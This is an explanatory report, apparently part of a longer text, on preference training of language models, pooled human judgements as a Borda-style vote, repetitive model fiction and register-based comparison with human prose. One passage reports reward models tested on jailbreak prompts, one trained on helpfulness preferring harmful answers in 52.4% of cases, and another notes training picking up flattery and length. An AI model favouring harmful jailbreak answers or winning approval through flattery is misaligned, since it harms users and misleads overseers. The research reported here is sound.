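# Matching distributions and conditioning rewards on register: alternatives to pooled human preference in language-model training

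## How preference training works, and the two assumptions in question

Preference training is a late stage in building a chatbot or writing assistant. The language model has already learned to predict text from a very large body of writing, and has usually been trained further on a smaller set of good example responses. Developers then adjust it to favour the kinds of response that people judged better over the kinds they judged worse. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces its roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an influential early case, InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on people's comparisons of model outputs. The study's labellers preferred the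 outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

For tasks with a right answer, such as a maths problem or a program that must pass tests, a checking program can supply the training signal. Developers use preferences when no right answer exists. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on the subject, gives examples: which poem is better, which explanation is clearer, which tone is kinder. Fiction, essays and advice are also in this group, and researchers have proposed two changes to the standard method for such writing. One makes the score depend on the kind of text and the community it is for. The other trains the model so that its outputs, taken together, have the same spread as a target such as human writing. Each change drops a different assumption of the standard method, and both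 assumptions can be located in the mathematics.

### A language model as a distribution

Given a prompt x, a language model π assigns a probability, usually written π(y | x), to every possible response y. This is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens (words or pieces of words), each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The model generates text by sampling from this distribution one token at a time, so the same prompt can yield a different response on every run. Two models can both write an excellent first line for a ghost story and still differ greatly in how many different first lines they produce.

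Supervised fine-tuning, the stage before preference training, trains the model on prompts paired with example responses. It lowers the average of −log π(y | x) over those pairs, where π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to response y after prompt x, and so makes the examples more probable. This is equivalent to lowering a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The KL divergence from p to π is the average of log(p(y)/π(y)) over texts drawn from p, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) derives the equivalence by taking p to be the distribution of the training texts and splitting the logarithm into two terms. One term gives the fine-tuning loss, and the other depends only on the training texts, so changing the model cannot affect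 it. Lowering the loss therefore lowers the divergence by the same amount. This divergence is called the "forward" KL divergence because it averages over the target distribution, p.

Supervised fine-tuning already matches a distribution. If three in ten of the example stories open with the weather, a perfectly fitted model opens three in ten of its stories with the weather. This is also its weakness, because much human text is not worth reproducing as often as it occurs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a coding assistant, which should recognise common programming mistakes but write code that resembles the rare high-quality work in its training data. Comparisons between answers offer a way to select for quality. They are also easier to collect than good examples, since people can tell which of two answers is better even when they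 could not write the better one.

### From comparisons to a reward

Turning choices into scores requires a model of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It supposes that every response has a score, or reward, r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring response a to response b depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

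Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each have an even chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons determine rewards only relative to those of other responses to the same prompt.

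A reward model is a neural network that estimates r. Developers commonly take the fine-tuned language model and add a final layer that outputs a single number. They then show it many pairs, each with a chosen response and a rejected one, and minimise the average of

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The loss falls as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. When annotators disagree about a pair, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is finite. If 70% of annotators pick a over b, the gap is about 0.85, because σ(0.85) ≈ 0.7.

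With the reward model in hand, developers train the language model to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average score of the model's own responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref, which is normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. The number β sets the weight of the penalty relative to the score. When training makes a response ten times as likely as it was under the reference model, the penalty on that response is β times the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3β, and its reward has to be higher by that amount to offset it.

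Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety by preventing mode collapse, in which outputs concentrate on a few of the many acceptable ones. According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from the same course, the first work to apply RLHF to language models adjusted β during training to hold the divergence at a chosen level, and later recipes mostly settled on a small fixed value. Some 2026 recipes, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, omit the penalty. Those recipes are for agents that use tools, though, and Lambert connects the penalty's shrinking role with rewards that a program can verify, which are much harder to exploit than a learned reward model. Writing has no such verifier, so the original reasons for the penalty still apply there.

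Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. It uses the fact that any reward can be written, up to a constant for each prompt, as β times the log of the ratio between the best model's probability for a response and the reference model's. Putting that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels the constant and leaves a classification loss, which developers can minimise by training the language model directly on the comparisons. The two methods have the same ideal solution but can produce different results in practice. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) points out that DPO's loss contains no explicit penalty term, so a DPO-trained model can put probability on responses that the reference model would never have given. This report treats both methods as standard preference optimisation because both aim for a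 high expected score under one reward while staying near a starting model.

### The two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence is not symmetrical, and the direction in which it is measured matters for the variety of a model's output. Suppose a prompt asks for the opening of a short story, and the target distribution is 49.5% comic openings, 49.5% sombre ones and 1% garbled text. Of two imperfect models, the narrow one nearly always writes comic openings, and the broad one produces all three kinds equally often.

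| | Comic | Sombre | Garbled | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow model | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Broad model | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |

Forward KL averages over the target's texts. Nearly half of those are sombre, and the narrow model gives them about a fiftieth of the probability they should have, so its forward KL is large. Reverse KL averages over the model's own texts. The narrow model rarely produces a sombre opening, so the omission has little effect on its reverse KL. A third of the broad model's output is garbled, and this accounts for most of its reverse KL. Forward KL therefore favours the broad model and is commonly called "mass-covering", while reverse KL favours the narrow one and is called "mode-seeking".

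Supervised fine-tuning minimises forward KL divergence. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) proved in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* that maximising the penalised reinforcement-learning objective is the same as minimising reverse KL to a target distribution that the reward, the reference model and β jointly define. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) warn in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* against concluding that the direction of the divergence explains why preference-trained models lose variety. The implicit target may itself concentrate on a few texts, in which case a model that matches it perfectly will lack variety whichever direction of the divergence it was trained to minimise.

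### Properties that no single text has

A pointwise objective scores each output alone and averages the scores. Expected reward is pointwise, so a story's score is the same whether the model's other stories are all different or all identical. A distributional objective depends on the outputs as a set.

*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) uses short biographies to distinguish pointwise conditions from distributional ones. "Every biography is about an athlete" is pointwise, because one can check it text by text. "Half of the biographies are about women" is distributional, because it describes the model's output as a whole, and one can't tell from a single biography whether the model meets it.

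A reward for single texts cannot express the second condition. If a biography of a woman receives reward a, a biography of a man receives reward b, and the model writes about women with frequency p, the expected reward is pa + (1 − p)b. This is linear in p, so it is highest at all women if a is larger, at all men if b is larger, and the same for every proportion if they are equal. With the KL penalty, the objective is no longer linear, and the right gap between a and b can put its peak at one half. But the reward itself does not specify that proportion, and the gap needed to reach it depends on the reference model. Khalifa and colleagues used a GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies, which wrote about women 7.4% of the time. The optimum weights each text's reference probability by exp(r/β), so a would have to exceed b by about 2.5β for that model. A reference model with a different imbalance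 would need a different gap.

Khalifa and colleagues instead built the goal into the distribution they trained the model to match. They chose the distribution closest to the original model among all those in which half the biographies are about women. The share of biographies about women rose from 7.4% to about 36%, still well short of 50%, which shows that specifying a distributional goal exactly does not guarantee reaching it.

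Distribution matching trains a model so that the full range of its outputs resembles a target distribution. The boundary with standard preference optimisation is not perfectly sharp, because the KL penalty is itself a distributional term, and Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues place penalised reinforcement learning between the two. They insist, however, that in distribution matching the developer specifies the target explicitly, whereas in the penalised objective it results from a reward, a reference model and a β that nobody chose with a distribution in mind.

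### Two assumptions

The objective contains two assumptions. The first, in the reward function r, is that one reward fits all texts and readers. The second, in the maximisation, is that people want the highest-scoring output.

The reward model takes the prompt and the response as inputs, but nothing about who will read the text. A prompt may reveal what kind of writing it calls for, as "write a press release" does, so a single reward model can adapt to some extent. But developers pool the comparisons used to train it, treating judgements from many people, about many kinds of text, as if they came from one judge with one standard. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists what the resulting number compresses, including honesty, tone, length and taste, as well as the annotator's culture and the interface they used. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 theorem, the classical justification for a single utility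 scale, requires preferences to be consistent in several ways. Lambert argues that judgements of text meet essentially none of these conditions, because they drift, depend on framing and can even be circular.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites agreement rates between annotators of 68% and 72% in two well-known projects, where chance would give 50% on two-way choices. These figures alone do not refute the assumption, since the Bradley-Terry model predicts disagreement whenever two responses are close in quality. Systematic disagreement, where one group reliably prefers what another reliably rejects, is a more serious problem for it. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) found that reward training recovers an annotator's underlying preferences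 when the annotator's choices follow the assumed model, and that wrong assumptions about how annotators choose can produce badly tuned models. The paper suggests that diverse viewpoints among annotators could cause this problem.

One likely source of patterned disagreement is register, the variety of language used in a particular situation. News reports, forum replies and literary fiction, for example, have different standards for length, directness and ornament. The remedy is to condition the reward, so that the score depends on a stated or inferred domain, community or register as well as on the prompt and response.

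That remedy would leave the second assumption in place. Korbak, Perez and Buckley consider an ideal case in which the reward captures human preferences perfectly and one text really is the best. Pure reward maximisation then puts all probability on that text, but we would still not want a language model that produced nothing else, since someone who asks for ten story ideas does not want the best idea ten times. The KL penalty reduces this problem but does not remove its source. *Beyond RLHF* describes the resulting dilemma for developers. As preference data accumulate, they should rely less on the reference model and let β shrink. But the model becomes deterministic as β goes to zero, and keeping β above zero still limits what the model can learn from the data.

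For many tasks, the top-scoring output is the one people want. Korbak, Perez and Buckley acknowledge a case for seeking it in translation and summarisation. Rafailov and colleagues give an example against copying human proportions: if half the population believes a misconception, a model should know about the belief but not assert it in half of its answers. Distribution matching suits tasks with many acceptable outputs, but even then someone has to decide which distribution to match.

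The two remedies are independent. If a developer conditions the reward on register and then maximises it, the model will probably write mostly one kind of sonnet and one kind of forum reply, each suited to its setting. A developer who instead matches the overall spread of a large, mixed body of human prose could get a model whose writing is varied but which still answers forum questions like a newspaper article.

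The two ideas can also be combined. Khalifa and colleagues set one condition on every text and another on the whole set, requiring all biographies to be about athletes and half to be about women. The share about athletes rose from 17.5% to 92.9%, and the share about women from 7.4% to 31.9%. When they replaced athletes with scientists, the share about scientists rose from about 1% to only 74.7%, and the share about women reached only 28.8%. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) joins the two ideas by defining a model's language as human-like to the extent that its linguistic features have the same distribution as those of human texts in the same register. The definition is meant for measuring models rather than training them, but a training target based on it would drop both assumptions.

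## What a reward model learns when preferences are pooled

A reward model gives each response to a prompt a single score, even when the people who supplied its training data wanted different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how such a score combines conflicting choices. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a judge's choice but is not an input to the reward model. In most preference datasets, hidden context includes the judge's identity and, if the instructions allowed more than one standard, the standard the judge applied.

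### Pooled comparisons as a vote

Their main theorem is that a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count. In an election, this rule gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks them above a rival, and the candidate with the most points wins. The fitted reward likewise ranks each response by its average chance of beating the other responses when a randomly drawn judge compares them.

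The result follows from the loss function. At the minimum of the loss, a tiny change to any one reward makes no difference, and for a response a this condition works out as

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ P(a preferred to c),

where both sums run over all the other responses c. The left side is the number of contests the reward model predicts a will win, and the right side is the number a wins on average in the data. The totals of wins therefore determine the rewards. Two responses with the same total get the same reward, even if every reader finds the first one passable while half of them love the second and half hate it.

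The theorem assumes a finite set of responses, unlimited comparisons, an equal chance of comparison for every pair, and a reward function that can give any response any score. Real training meets none of these conditions. Developers have few comparisons for each prompt, and a neural network has to generalise from one text to another. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of links between voting theory and machine learning, cites a further objection from Dai and Fleisig that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model has a vast space of possible outputs and changes while developers are still collecting data. The Borda result is best taken as a description of the ideal case.

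Suppose readers rank three versions of a passage, in plain, middling and literary prose. Of the readers, 45% rank plain first, middling second and literary last. Another 45% rank them in the reverse order. The remaining 10% rank middling first, then plain, then literary.

| | Against plain | Against middling | Against literary | Average | Fitted reward | Ranked first by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
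| Middling | 55% | – | 55% | 55% | 0.13 | 10% |
| Plain | – | 45% | 55% | 50% | 0 | 45% |
| Literary | 45% | 45% | – | 45% | −0.13 | 45% |

Middling prose wins both of its pairwise comparisons by 55 to 45, because each large group prefers it to the other group's favourite. It therefore gets the highest reward, although only one reader in ten ranks it first. A language model that maximised this reward would write middling prose for everyone.

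Middling prose would be a reasonable choice for an editor who had to print one version, since nobody ranks it last. But a chatbot answers readers one at a time, so it could give each reader their first choice if it knew which group they belonged to. The pooled reward doesn't take the reader's group as an input.

Middling prose also wins under simple majority rule, so the example doesn't depend on the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case that does, with three abstract options that we can imagine as stories. An experimental story is worth 10 to 60% of readers and nothing to the rest. A competent story is worth 3 to 90% of readers and 1 to the others, and a dull story is worth 2 to everybody. The experimental story beats each rival by 60 to 40 and has the highest average value, 6 against 2.8 and 2. But the competent story beats the dull one by 90 to 10, which lifts its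 average win rate to 65%, so it gets the highest reward. If developers had left the dull story out of the comparisons, the experimental one would have come first. The reward for a text can thus depend on which other texts are included in the comparisons.

### When pooling does harm

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to pooled preferences ranks responses by their average value to readers if individual opinions vary around that average independently and in the same way for every response. Ordinary noise, such as lapses of attention, may come close to meeting this condition. The ranking can depart from average value when some responses divide readers more than others, as those in an ornate or experimental style might.

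Comparisons also record which response a reader preferred but not how strongly. If half of all readers find an ornate story 3 points better than a plain one and the other half find it 1 point worse, the ornate story is better on average. If the first half find it only 1 point better and the second half find it 3 points worse, the plain story is better on average. Both populations produce the same 50–50 split, so no method that learns from comparisons alone can tell them apart. The paper's example is a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users have high incomes and mildly prefer not to read about grants for poor students, so their votes can remove information that a minority badly needs.

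Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect of mixed standards on real reward models. They used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which raters chose the more helpful response in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. They then gave the trained models pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness alone preferred the harmful answer in 52.4% of cases, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness alone and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

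In this experiment's original dataset, it was clear from the prompts which standard applied, since most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and a single reward model learned when to apply each standard. To hide the standard, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite standard. Likewise, the request "write a story" specifies the form but not which of two readers sent it.

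Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, put a lower limit on the cost of this missing information. They assume that the population consists of K groups, each with its own Bradley-Terry reward, and that every group supplies at least a share ρ of the judgements on every prompt. They then prove that the prediction loss of any single Bradley-Terry model is at least

2ρK × (variance between the groups' average choice probabilities) + an entropy term,

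where the variance is averaged over prompts and the entropy term reflects the remaining randomness in the data. More data or a larger network can't push the loss below this floor. The floor rises as the groups' choices diverge.

In the three-styles example, a model given each reader's group could predict every choice with certainty. The best single reward gives middling prose a 53% chance against plain and a 57% chance against literary, and 57% is the highest probability it assigns to any choice. The variance term disappears if the groups agree, so the theorem shows how much worse a single reward would predict if readers were divided, but evidence about readers is needed to establish whether they are.

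### How far readers of prose agree

In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a study of training models to write stories, three expert annotators judged 500 pairs of stories. Any two annotators agreed on the better story between 76.8% and 84.8% of the time, higher than the 68% and 72% reported for two well-known preference projects. But each pair contained one story from the trained model and one from the same model before training, and a large gap in quality would have made many of the choices easy.

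Agreement also depends on what the judges are asked about. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) had people compare human-written scientific passages with a language model's rewrites of them. They tended to prefer the rewrites, especially for clarity and excitement. On trustworthiness and authenticity, some raters clearly favoured the originals and others strongly favoured the rewrites. Pooling conceals this patterned disagreement because firm, opposite opinions average out to something like indifference. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a study of machine-written fiction, warns that when agreement is near chance, a majority vote reflects whichever annotators happened to take part. It recommends describing the distribution of preferences, including distinct types of annotator, instead of reducing them to one win rate.

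*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests how reward models judge writing. Its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of responses in eight genres, including poetry, fiction, advertising and functional documents. Twenty language models wrote the responses. The researchers screened out responses with factual errors, bad grammar or clear departures from the prompt, and trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A reward model counts as correct on a pair if it gives the higher score to the response the annotators preferred.

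Four standard reward models, which read a text and output a number, averaged 52.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Three others write out their reasoning before they choose. The best of these scored 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese, but the other two scored between 50% and 63%, so the average for the three across both languages was about 65%. General-purpose chatbots acting as judges averaged 53.9%, and those with extended reasoning did no better than the rest. The evidence that reasoning improves accuracy therefore depends heavily on one model.

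The low average is also open to doubt. One of the four standard reward models was built to judge mathematics, and its English results match another model's exactly in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Leaving out the mathematics model raises the average only to about 54%, so the finding still holds. The large differences between genres are less certain, because some may rest on very few pairs. The mathematics model's 18.2% on Chinese poetry, for example, is the score for getting two of eleven pairs right.

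The 81.8% suggests that readers share some standard a model can learn, despite the 52.7%, because no model could predict four verdicts in five unless the verdicts followed some pattern in the texts. The pattern may be partly a product of the study, since only four people annotated the English texts, after eight hours of training with a shared rubric and group discussion of disagreements. Length may also have helped. Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length, but the preferred English responses average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. However, the standard reward models could have used the same difference in length, and they stayed near chance.

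The benchmark also didn't select strongly for agreement. It required two of three annotators to agree on the better response, which always happens when no annotator scores the two equally. Requiring the scores to differ by at least one point did more to remove close calls. Some contested pairs probably remain and would limit any model's accuracy, but a limit of 81.8% or higher can't explain scores near 50%.

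More likely, most reward models never learned much about literary quality. Ying and colleagues conclude that they mainly learn to detect objective errors, which the screening had removed. Pooling may contribute if a standard fitted mostly to factual answers works poorly for fiction, in which case genre-specific reward models would help. But a shortage of fiction in the training data would produce the same scores. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train a reward model on plenty of writing judgements from many readers and test whether information about each reader improved its predictions.

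### Lighthouse keepers and the taste for the familiar

The writing of finished models provides another kind of evidence. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave four models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, five slightly different wordings of the prompt "write a story". Of the 20,000 stories they collected, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words. A lighthouse appears in 51.2% of the stories and a character called Elias in 26.5%. The name Elias is about 900 times as frequent in these stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels.

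Hamilton and Mimno looked for the source in the public training data of the Allen Institute's OLMo 3. The words are rare in its pretraining text. They are more common in stories from the later stages of post-training than in stories from the earlier stages.

| Training stage | Stories | Share containing a core word |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 6,876 | 8.0% |
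| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

These figures suggest that preference training may be responsible, but they don't prove it. Even 10.9% is far below 88.3%, and Hamilton and Mimno say that the frequency of the words in the training data can't explain their dominance, so something amplified a small minority of stories. They guess that alignment steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the training stories, and that lighthouse keepers remain. If so, the cause would be caution rather than compromise between tastes. They also counted only the accepted story in each preference pair. If the rejected stories contained just as many lighthouses, training on the comparisons would not have favoured lighthouses.

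Poems are similarly repetitive. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) found that every model it tested used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Other common words vary by model family. "Quiet" appears in 66% of poems by OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, and "world" in as many as 63% of those by the Qwen3 models. A single pooled human taste would not by itself explain these differences, so each developer's data and methods must play a part.

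Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a more general mechanism, which they call typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process. If annotators do the same, they will favour predictable text among answers of equal merit. Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + noise,

where r_true is the real usefulness of the response, π_ref is a model fresh from pretraining, whose probabilities stand in for familiarity, and α is the strength of the bias. To measure α they took 6,874 pairs from HelpSteer, a dataset of rated assistant responses, in which both responses to a prompt had the same correctness score. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model to measure familiarity and 0.65 using another, each with a margin of 0.07.

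A positive α can have large effects because the penalised objective turns it into an exponent. Among equally useful responses, the ideal trained model raises each response's original probability to the power 1 + α/β and then rescales. If α equals β, a joke that was three times as likely as another becomes nine times as likely. The measured values can't be used directly in this formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated them from the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole response. HelpSteer also consists of general assistant tasks rather than fiction, and two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, qualities that may correlate with predictability.

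Typicality bias partly competes with pooling as an explanation for blandness. If every reader mildly prefers the familiar, separating readers into groups won't remove the blandness. But a positive α in a whole dataset doesn't establish that individuals have this preference. If middling prose were also the most common kind in the three-styles example, the pooled reward would rise with familiarity even though 90% of the readers prefer another style. Estimating α separately for each annotator would show how much of the bias comes from individual preferences and how much from averaging them.

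Much of the narrowing also appears to happen before preference training. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, had two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, write short stories at each stage of training. They scored each family's stories with the other family's base model, which measured how surprising each word was. Supervised fine-tuning made the OLMo-2 stories 9.2% less surprising than the base model's, and the Zephyr stories 24.9% less. After preference training, the reductions were slightly smaller, at 7.0% and 24.0%. Preference training still changed the writing, since the stories became less surprising when measured by each family's own final model, but not when measured by the other family's base model.

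Nik Khah and Bahreini also had the models judge pairs of stories. Training shifted their choices towards the more predictable story by less than one percentage point at the best estimate, although the data can't rule out a shift of about five points on the most unequal pairs. The judges were 7-billion-parameter language models, so the result doesn't show whether human raters have a typicality bias. But it weakens the idea that preference training necessarily passes such a bias on to the model's own judgments.

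### Do aggregate preferences suppress quirks?

In *Why AI writing is mid*, an essay in the Interconnects newsletter, Lambert argues from experience of training these models that "aggregate preferences suppress quirks". Companies tune their models for an average user, but real users probably disagree about what good writing is. The features that make a writer distinctive please some readers and annoy others, so they score poorly when preferences are averaged. This is an informal version of the Borda result, and the three-styles example shows that the argument holds when readers are divided in certain ways.

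Lambert lists pooling as one of several causes of weak model prose, and the others would apply even if all readers agreed. Style competes with other training goals, such as helpfulness and honesty, and is harder to measure. Good prose takes longer to read, and annotators who earn a fixed sum per item have a reason to hurry. Training also picks up easier signals, such as length and flattery, and developers teach models to avoid strong opinions, which Lambert thinks the best writing needs. Lambert adds that, for commercial reasons, no company will give up performance in mathematics or coding for slightly better prose. Lambert also says that the Kimi K2 models, from the Chinese company Moonshot, have a reputation for creative writing, and attributes this to careful work on data or training. If Moonshot also pooled its preference data, then pooling allows better prose than the slogan implies.

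The argument would be weaker if individual readers largely agreed about the texts that Lambert would call distinctive, since there would then be no conflicting tastes to average out. It would also be weaker if a model trained on the choices of a single reader with strong tastes wrote equally bland prose, which would point to the optimiser or the other causes on the list. Nik Khah and Bahreini's result already counts partly against it, because the largest drop in surprise came with supervised fine-tuning. However, developers may have taken the example responses from models that had already been through preference training.

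A direct test would compare one reward model fitted to all the annotators with separate reward models fitted to groups of annotators with similar taste, keeping the annotators, their pay and their instructions the same. If the separate models predicted each group's new choices no better than the pooled one, and language models trained on them wrote no more distinctively, pooling could not be causing much of the damage.

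## Registers, and how far model prose departs from them

Pooled judgements can conflict because readers have different tastes or because the texts belong to different registers. The same reader may like contractions in a forum reply and dislike them in a legal notice. Linguists measure differences between registers by counting grammatical features, and the same counts can show how far a model's prose departs from what people write in a given situation.

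### What makes a register

Biber and Conrad, in *Register, Genre, and Style*, define a register by the situation in which it is used, including its purpose. They describe the situation, find the linguistic features common in it, and explain why those features suit it. In conversation, for example, people address each other directly, so "I", "you" and questions are frequent. A news reporter has no particular person to address and little reason to mention personal feelings, so these features are rare in news reports. Very few registers have a word or construction of their own. Conversation and news both contain nouns and pronouns, but in different proportions.

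Genre concerns the conventions that shape a complete text, such as the way a letter opens and closes. A genre feature may occur only once, while register features recur throughout the text. The methods section of a medical paper is hard to classify because its place in the paper is a genre convention, but Biber and Conrad also count methods sections as a possible register.

A dialect belongs to a group of speakers, such as the people of a region or social class, rather than to a situation. Dialect and register overlap when speakers change dialect to suit the occasion. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which Black American participants preferred mainstream US English in formal settings and were more open to African American English in informal ones. For these speakers, a dialect feature can also signal register.

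Personal style reflects an author's aesthetic preferences. Short sentences in a thriller may be the author's habit, or they may suit a chase scene. Comparing the book with the author's essays and with other people's thrillers would help separate the two explanations.

Topic is what a text is about, so a match report and a chat about the match share a topic but not a register. Topic can still affect grammatical counts. An article on deforestation and pollution will contain many nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives) because "deforestation" and "pollution" are themselves nominalisations. A fair comparison therefore needs human and model texts on similar topics.

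### Counting features

The standard list of 67 features comes from a 1988 book by the linguist Douglas Biber. A program counts each feature in a text and converts the count to a rate, usually per 1,000 words. Some features are easy to detect. *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (2026), which uses a version of the list, identifies nominalisations by the endings -tion, -ment, -ness and -ity. Other features, such as the agentless passive ("the window was broken", which leaves out who broke it), require a grammatical analysis of the sentence.

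Biber found that many of these features rise and fall together across 23 registers, and grouped them into six dimensions.

| Dimension | Features that raise the score | Features that lower it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Involved or informational | Contractions, "I" and "you", present tense, verbs such as "think" | Nouns, long words, prepositions, adjectives before nouns |
| 2. Narrative or non-narrative | Past tense, third-person pronouns | – |
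| 3. Explicit or situation-dependent reference | Relative clauses with "who" or "which", nominalisations | Adverbs of time and place |
| 4. Overt persuasion | Infinitives, "will", "must", verbs such as "recommend" | – |
| 5. Abstract or non-abstract | Passives, linking words such as "however" | – |
| 6. Information elaborated in real time | "That" clauses after verbs, demonstratives | – |

A text's score on a dimension is a weighted sum of its feature rates, each measured in standard deviations (typical distances) from the average. On the first dimension, contractions have a weight of 0.90 and nouns −0.80. If a text's rate of contractions is two standard deviations above average and its rate of nouns is one below, those features add 1.8 and 0.8 to its score, which moves it towards the involved end, where conversation lies.

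### Seven models in five registers

Nieth and colleagues used the 67 features to compare human texts with the output of seven open instruction-tuned models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. The human texts, all from before ChatGPT's release, were transcribed conversations, introductions to computational linguistics papers, wikiHow instructions, stories from a Reddit forum and BBC news articles. The prompts described the situation and the content, such as a paper's title and abstract, but contained none of the text itself, so the models had to infer the appropriate register.

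Each text, cut to about 400 words, became a list of 67 rates. Nieth and colleagues then compared 600 model texts with 600 human texts in each register, using a distance called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from the similarity of two texts,

similarity = exp(−d²/2h²),

where d is the distance between their lists of rates and h is a scale set from the typical distance between texts. Identical lists have a similarity of 1, and very different ones a similarity near 0. The squared MMD is then

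average similarity of human texts to each other + average similarity of model texts to each other − 2 × average similarity of human texts to model texts.

With this kind of similarity, the true distance is zero only if the two distributions are the same, so matching the human averages isn't enough. Suppose human texts have an average similarity of 0.6 to each other, and every text a model writes has exactly the average human rates. The model's texts then have a similarity of 1 to each other and perhaps an average of 0.73 to the human ones. The squared MMD is 0.6 + 1 − 2 × 0.73 = 0.14, even though every average matches, because the model's texts don't vary.

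To find out how large a distance could arise by chance, Nieth and colleagues repeatedly compared two separate samples of human texts. The squared MMD between them rarely exceeded about 0.0025 in any register. Every model was further than that from the human texts in every register. Relative to this baseline, the gap was widest in conversation and much smaller in wikiHow instructions.

Which models came closest to human writing depended on the register. Qwen 3 models were closest in conversation, stories and news, and Apertus 70B was closest in academic introductions and instructions. Size did not determine the order, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model did well in nearly every register. Apertus and the Qwen models were generally among the closest in all five registers, so the changes in order were limited, but a single averaged score would have hidden them.

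Other results also support treating registers separately. A simple classifier trained to tell human from model texts by the 67 features was right 88.1% of the time when it used one rule for all registers. Classifiers trained on one register each were right between 92.0% and 98.8% of the time, so some signs of machine writing must differ between registers. Other signs were widespread. Every model tended to use more nominalisations and present participle clauses (as in "smiling, she opened the door") than people did, except the Qwen models when writing stories.

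The models also varied less than people in four of the five registers. Conversation was the exception, but that comparison is imperfect because the human texts are transcripts of real speech, while the models were prompted to write a conversation. A model might reasonably respond with scripted dialogue, as in a play, which is a different register.

Adding up to three human examples to the prompt usually helped only a little, though it greatly improved the smallest Llama model's stories and news articles. Nieth and colleagues tested reworded prompts only in conversation, where the rewording did not change how the models ranked. They also caution that the texts closest to the human distribution need not be fluent, accurate or convincing, since the distance measures only how well the grammar fits the register.

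### Before and after instruction tuning

All seven models had been through instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests and usually includes both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. An earlier experiment, which Nieth and colleagues cite, compared models with and without it. The researchers gave models roughly the first 500 words of thousands of human texts, including news, fiction, academic articles and blogs. They asked the tuned models to continue in the same style, tone and diction, while the base models continued the text without instructions. They then compared each continuation with the next 500 words by the human author.

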